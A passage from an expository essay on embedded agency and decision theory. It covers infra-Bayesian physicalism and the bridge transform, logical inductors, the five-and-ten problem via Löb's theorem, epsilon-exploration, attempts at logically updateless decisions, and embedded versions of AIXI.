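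Kosoy tentatively answered that worry by proposing to limit the successor's reasoning. The successor would estimate each policy's consequences with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the rest of its computing power to search through more policies. Kosoy said she needed to think more about this. She also conceded that human programmers can't realistically write formal models of themselves into an AI.

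The proposal does better than UDT in the anti-Newcomb problem, but the agent still has to search the world for whatever depends on its precursor's output, instead of whatever depends on S. Partial correlations are no easier to measure between designers than between programs.

### Deriving which programs a universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, late 2021) sets out Kosoy's later theory, which goes back to source code and is meant to make the search exact. An "infra-Bayesian" agent uses a set of probability distributions where it can't settle on one, and judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

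A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The "bridge transform" uses the connections between the two to derive which programs the universe runs. Kosoy explained the idea to Filan (2022) in episode 14 of his podcast AXRP. The method compares how the physical world looks if a program outputs 0 with how it looks if the program outputs 1. If the two pictures have nothing in common, the universe is running the program, but if they are identical, you can't be sure that it is.

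In an intermediate case, a lamp is green with probability 90% if the program outputs 0 and 30% if it outputs 1, and is otherwise red. The two distributions overlap by 30% on green and 10% on red, for a total of 40%. The transform then gives a probability of at most 40% that the program isn't running.

The transform assigns each physical state a set of "computational universes", each of which lists every program's output. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, there are four such lists: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the physical state reveals only that the first program outputs 0, the set is {00, 01}. In that case, the first program is running, and the second may or may not be.

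An agent that has obtained S by quining can apply the same test to itself. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. It first supposes that S raises the left hand on the input "red room", then that S raises the right hand on that input. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running S on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room.

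This comes closer than anything else here to a definition of self-location. It needs no label, and no one has to decide what a minus sign means. But the agent has to learn how physics and computation are connected. Kosoy told Filan that the agent would start from a prior favouring simple hypotheses and use evidence to narrow them down.

The theory also leaves out some runs of S that UDT would count. Under UDT, the agent is responsible for every run of S, including runs on false memories. Kosoy and Appel object that such an agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn. Their agent is responsible for a run only if the universe has also run each step of the history remembered in it. They call this definition tentative, and they proved no guarantees about how well the agent performs.

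More strangely, the transform also restricts what the agent can value. The agent can use it to establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more programs. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore gains nothing by wanting a program not to run, since in the worst case it runs anyway. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's values.

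A selfish agent of this kind must regard death as the worst possible outcome. It can never object to extra copies of itself or prefer that a miserable life not happen at all. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have such preferences. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, so the theory needs an extension to describe them. Other possibilities are that the formalism contains a mistake, that people are unsure death is really the end, or that we simply have to accept the principle. One simple repair would allow other values, but the agent's conclusions would then no longer be consistent when it moved to a finer description of the world.

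Dai remained doubtful when Kosoy argued for her approach in the discussion of his 2023 list. In his experience, a philosophical problem that looks nearly solved tends to produce many new ones, and he thought an approach at such an early stage had a good chance of failing or getting stuck. He found her treatment of one of his puzzles plausible if the mathematics worked out, if somebody dealt with monotonicity, and if there was a satisfactory way to choose the agent's prior. An arbitrary choice would not satisfy him. Kosoy answered that the prior is subjective, but that different reasonable ways of measuring simplicity should lead to similar results.

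## Can an agent learn about itself instead of being given its source code?

Dai never explained how the mathematical intuition module would get its beliefs about what follows from each output. Proof search can supply some of these beliefs, but only when the agent finds a proof in time. Perhaps the agent could learn the rest, as people learn to estimate a long sum before adding it up.

### A market in mathematical sentences

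*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for this kind of learning and describes it as a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability that the reasoner gives the sentence. A slow background process proves theorems one by one, which settles the value of some shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

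Suppose the market priced every share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sold one share for each n would collect 30 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share, forever. So the prices can't stay at 30 cents. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the prices settle at about 10 cents.

The same pressure applies to sentences about programs, which could help an agent find its instances. The program T from the earlier example always agrees with the agent's code S. If both accept any number n as input, each sentence "S(n) = T(n)" is a theorem, because running both programs would eventually prove it. A trader who kept buying shares in these sentences would make unlimited profits unless their prices approached $1. A logical inductor therefore comes to assign probabilities near 1 to agreement on new inputs,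 even if a general proof that S and T are equivalent is far too long to find.

A logical inductor also learns what its own current prices are, and learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones. Such self-knowledge can lead to paradox, as with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A price well below 50 cents would be too low because it would make the sentence true, while a price of 50 cents or more would be too high because it would make the sentence false. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents over time, and no efficient trader can reliably exploit the small difference that remains.

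These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long that is. They call the algorithm impractical, and it doesn't make decisions. It also doesn't remove the need for source code, because the agent needs the text of S to write the sentence "S(n) = T(n)". An agent can use logical induction to learn how its code behaves and what else behaves the same way, but it has to get the code from somewhere else.

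### The option that the agent never takes

To decide, an agent also needs beliefs about the options it will reject. The five-and-ten problem shows how badly wrong these beliefs can be. In it, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money.

Demski and Garrabrant give an agent that knows its own code and the world's a choice between $5 and $10. The agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes, so taking the ten is better. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five.

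The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if you can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", you can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
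4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the argument contains no mistake. People can have equally odd beliefs about options they reject. Someone who is sure to take the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five". This belief does no harm, because the five is the worse option.

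A differently built agent could search for proofs about what taking each bill yields, shortest first, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the ten, because it is easy to prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. But if somebody rewrites the world program in a convoluted but equivalent way, the intended proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't reliably help either. An agent might believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and go left for fear of what else the damage would do.

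Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found the same problem in an agent that uses a logical inductor instead of proofs. The agent estimates how much it will get from taking the five and from taking the ten, and picks the option with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market and buys conditional contracts, which are bets that return the stake if their condition isn't met. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten.

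These bets are large enough to set the prices, so the agent takes the five. The bet on the five wins, and the stake on the ten comes back. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day. A better-informed trader couldn't profit by betting that the ten pays 10, because that stake would come back too. So the prices meet the standard for a logical inductor, and the agent takes the five every time.

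Readers noted in the comments that the agent in this example can prove what each bill is worth, so an inductor that respects simple logical connections and gives proved statements probability 1 will take the ten. But this fix again relies on a proof, and Garrabrant meant the example to stand for problems where the agent can't find one.

### Learning by experiment

An agent could correct its beliefs about the ten by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, regardless of its estimates. The wealthy trader then loses money each time the agent tries the ten, and the agent eventually takes the ten almost every time. But the agent also keeps making deliberate mistakes, and if it has many important decisions to make, one of these mistakes could be disastrous.

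Exploration creates a worse problem for UDT, because it can prevent an agent from detecting its own instances. Garrabrant shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also gets $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5 bill. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. On any given day, the bonus is therefore the same whichever bill the agent tries, and the $10 bill always earns it $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 bill, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets about $10 a day. An agent that reliably took the $5 bill would get about $105.

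The predictor is an instance of the agent, because its forecast depends on what the agent's procedure normally returns. But when the agent experiments by deviating at random, the procedure's normal output doesn't change, so the agent finds no connection between its choice and the forecast.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar case. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might profit from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but wouldn't be hired if they were disposed to steal.

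### A digit of π

Even if these problems were solved and the agent had sound beliefs about the consequences of each of its actions, UDT would still require it to choose as if it hadn't yet learned certain facts. This is straightforward for a coin toss, because the agent can go back to the probabilities it had before the toss. It is much harder for facts the agent has worked out by thinking.

Take the counterfactual mugging again, but let Omega use some distant digit of π instead of a coin. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even, and decides whether to pay the $10,000 if it is odd. The agent has computed the digit and knows that it is even. Let w be the probability that the agent gives to an odd digit, and let d be the amount by which paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. The expected gain from paying is

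10,000 × w × d − 100 × (1 − w).

| Beliefs the agent uses | w | d | Gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before it did much computing | 1/2 | 0 | −$50 |
| From after it computed the digit and studied Omega | 0 | 1 | −$100 |
| What UDT needs | 1/2 | 1 | +$4,950 |

At the early stage the agent has worked out neither the digit nor that Omega's prediction depends on S. Later it knows both. UDT requires the agent to forget the digit while remembering everything it has learned about Omega, and nobody knows how to do this in general. A logical inductor has earlier prices, but it has no prior that it could combine with later discoveries about Omega. Deleting the digit may not be enough, since an agent that traces Omega's routine step by step will compute it again.

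The agent locates its own instances by computing what depends on what, but the same computation can reveal facts that it is supposed to ignore under UDT. This is the second of Garrabrant's two obstacles.

Garrabrant argues that the problem is common outside puzzles. In poker, a player who acts differently only when holding a good hand reveals that the hand is good. His own example uses a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the agent knows and a predictor doesn't. The agent again chooses between the five and the ten. If the bit is 1 and the predictor expects the agent to take the five whenever the bit is 0, the agent also gets a large bonus, say $100.

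The best policy is to take the $10 when the bit is 1 and the $5 when it is 0, which averages $57.50. But an agent that already knows the bit always takes the $10, so it averages $10. If the bit is 1, its choice can't affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, and if the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win. An agent that foresaw this would want to commit itself in advance or rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory.

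### Attempts to be updateless about logic

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski (2017) replaced the missing prior with a long series of similar problems. If Omega repeats the mugging with one digit of π after another, an agent that always pays loses $100 about half the time and gains $10,000 the other half. It averages $4,950 per round, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing. Demski's agent calculates how well each strategy on a finite list would have done on average so far, and switches only when another beats its current one by more than a small margin.

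Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within this margin of the best strategy on the list. The proof requires that each strategy's average converges and that early mistakes eventually stop mattering. If an early decision has permanent effects, the agent ignores them.

The answer also depends on the choice of series. If Omega visits only when the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse, although each visit looks the same to the agent. Demski compares this choice to the choice of a prior in UDT, and suggests picking the broader series when in doubt.

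The theorem assumes too much to answer the embedding objection. Demski assumes a trustworthy account of what would have happened if the agent had followed each strategy, including how Omega would have responded, and an agent with such an account has already found its instances.

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor tries to avoid suppositions that contradict logic, since you can reason about a logically incoherent world only so far before you reach a contradiction. One of Taylor's alternatives is policy-dependent source code. When the agent considers an action that its code wouldn't return, it supposes that its programmers wrote different code. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent then can't infer anything about taking the ten from a proof that source code S takes the five, because an agent that took the ten would turn out not to be running S.

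Demski objected in the comments that these worlds might be consistent but very unlike ours. Suppose the agent has gone left many times and always received 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine that somebody programmed it to go right in spite of that history. Programs like that might exist mainly in strange worlds where going right yields 100, in which case the agent would go right. Taylor replied that the usual supposition is even stranger, since it requires a program that always picks the best option to pick a worse one. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the agent would choose well.

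Demski also raised the problem about π. An agent that refuses to learn logical facts has no reason to trust its beliefs about how source code is connected to behaviour, because discovering those connections takes reasoning. Taylor's agent does learn logical facts, and is updateless only about what it observes. It can therefore work out what its code does, but it will also compute the digit of π and refuse to pay. Taylor never claimed to have a finished theory, and later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than it had seemed.

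Diffractor's ten-part series *UDT1.01* (2024) tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The fifth part discusses logical inductors, and the eighth gives an algorithm.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Some researchers have recently dropped the requirement that an agent ignore evidence, and study only whether it can learn about itself as part of the world. Their work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans accordingly, but it treats itself as outside all of them.

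In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. This agent predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. Its behaviour is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes that behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

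Joint AIXI can then provably fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole series of observations shrinks to zero. But joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the sequences an adversary would choose, so nobody knows whether it would behave well. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions.

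In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own actions are evidence about what kind of universe it is in. If the agent gives the true universe nonzero probability, its predictions converge on the truth, including its predictions about itself.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how such an agent could discover another instance of itself without reading any code. Suppose two identical agents play each other without knowing that they are identical. Each starts with probability α that its opponent is a copy and probability 1 − α that the opponent's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. Let m be the probability that a strategy from the pool would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who always defected. If both players have defected throughout, the updated probability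 of a copy is proportional to α × m, since a single draw sets both players' strategies, while the probability of an independent opponent is proportional to (1 − α) × m², since two separate draws must both have produced such a strategy.

In this example the agents start to cooperate once a copy is the likelier explanation, which happens when

α > m / (1 + m).

With α at 10%, they defect until m falls below 1/9 and cooperate from then on. Twinky needed a way to judge how closely her clone's choice would match hers, and she could use a history like this to do so.

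But if m never falls below 20%, say because many strategies in the pool always defect, α has to be above one in six. Two copies that start at 10% will then defect forever, so neither finds out that the other would have cooperated too. This counts as an equilibrium in the theory because each agent's beliefs about what actually happens are accurate and its choices are best given its own beliefs. As in the five-and-ten problem, the mistaken belief is about an option that nobody takes.

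A preference for simple hypotheses makes this outcome less likely. The description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent with this preference starts with a high α.

The agents must also have hypotheses that include agents like themselves, which is hard to arrange. If each agent adds the other's strategy to its list of hypotheses, both change their beliefs and therefore their strategies, so the lists are out of date again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a predictor exists that avoids this loop and can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The paper offers this predictor as an alternative to reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Wyeth and Hutter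 think highly of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but consider it a serious limitation that such an agent still has unlimited computing power.

These agents don't follow UDT either. They use a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken, given everything you have observed. This is enough for them to cooperate with a copy of themselves. But in the counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen that the digit is even expects nothing in return for its $100, so it keeps the money.
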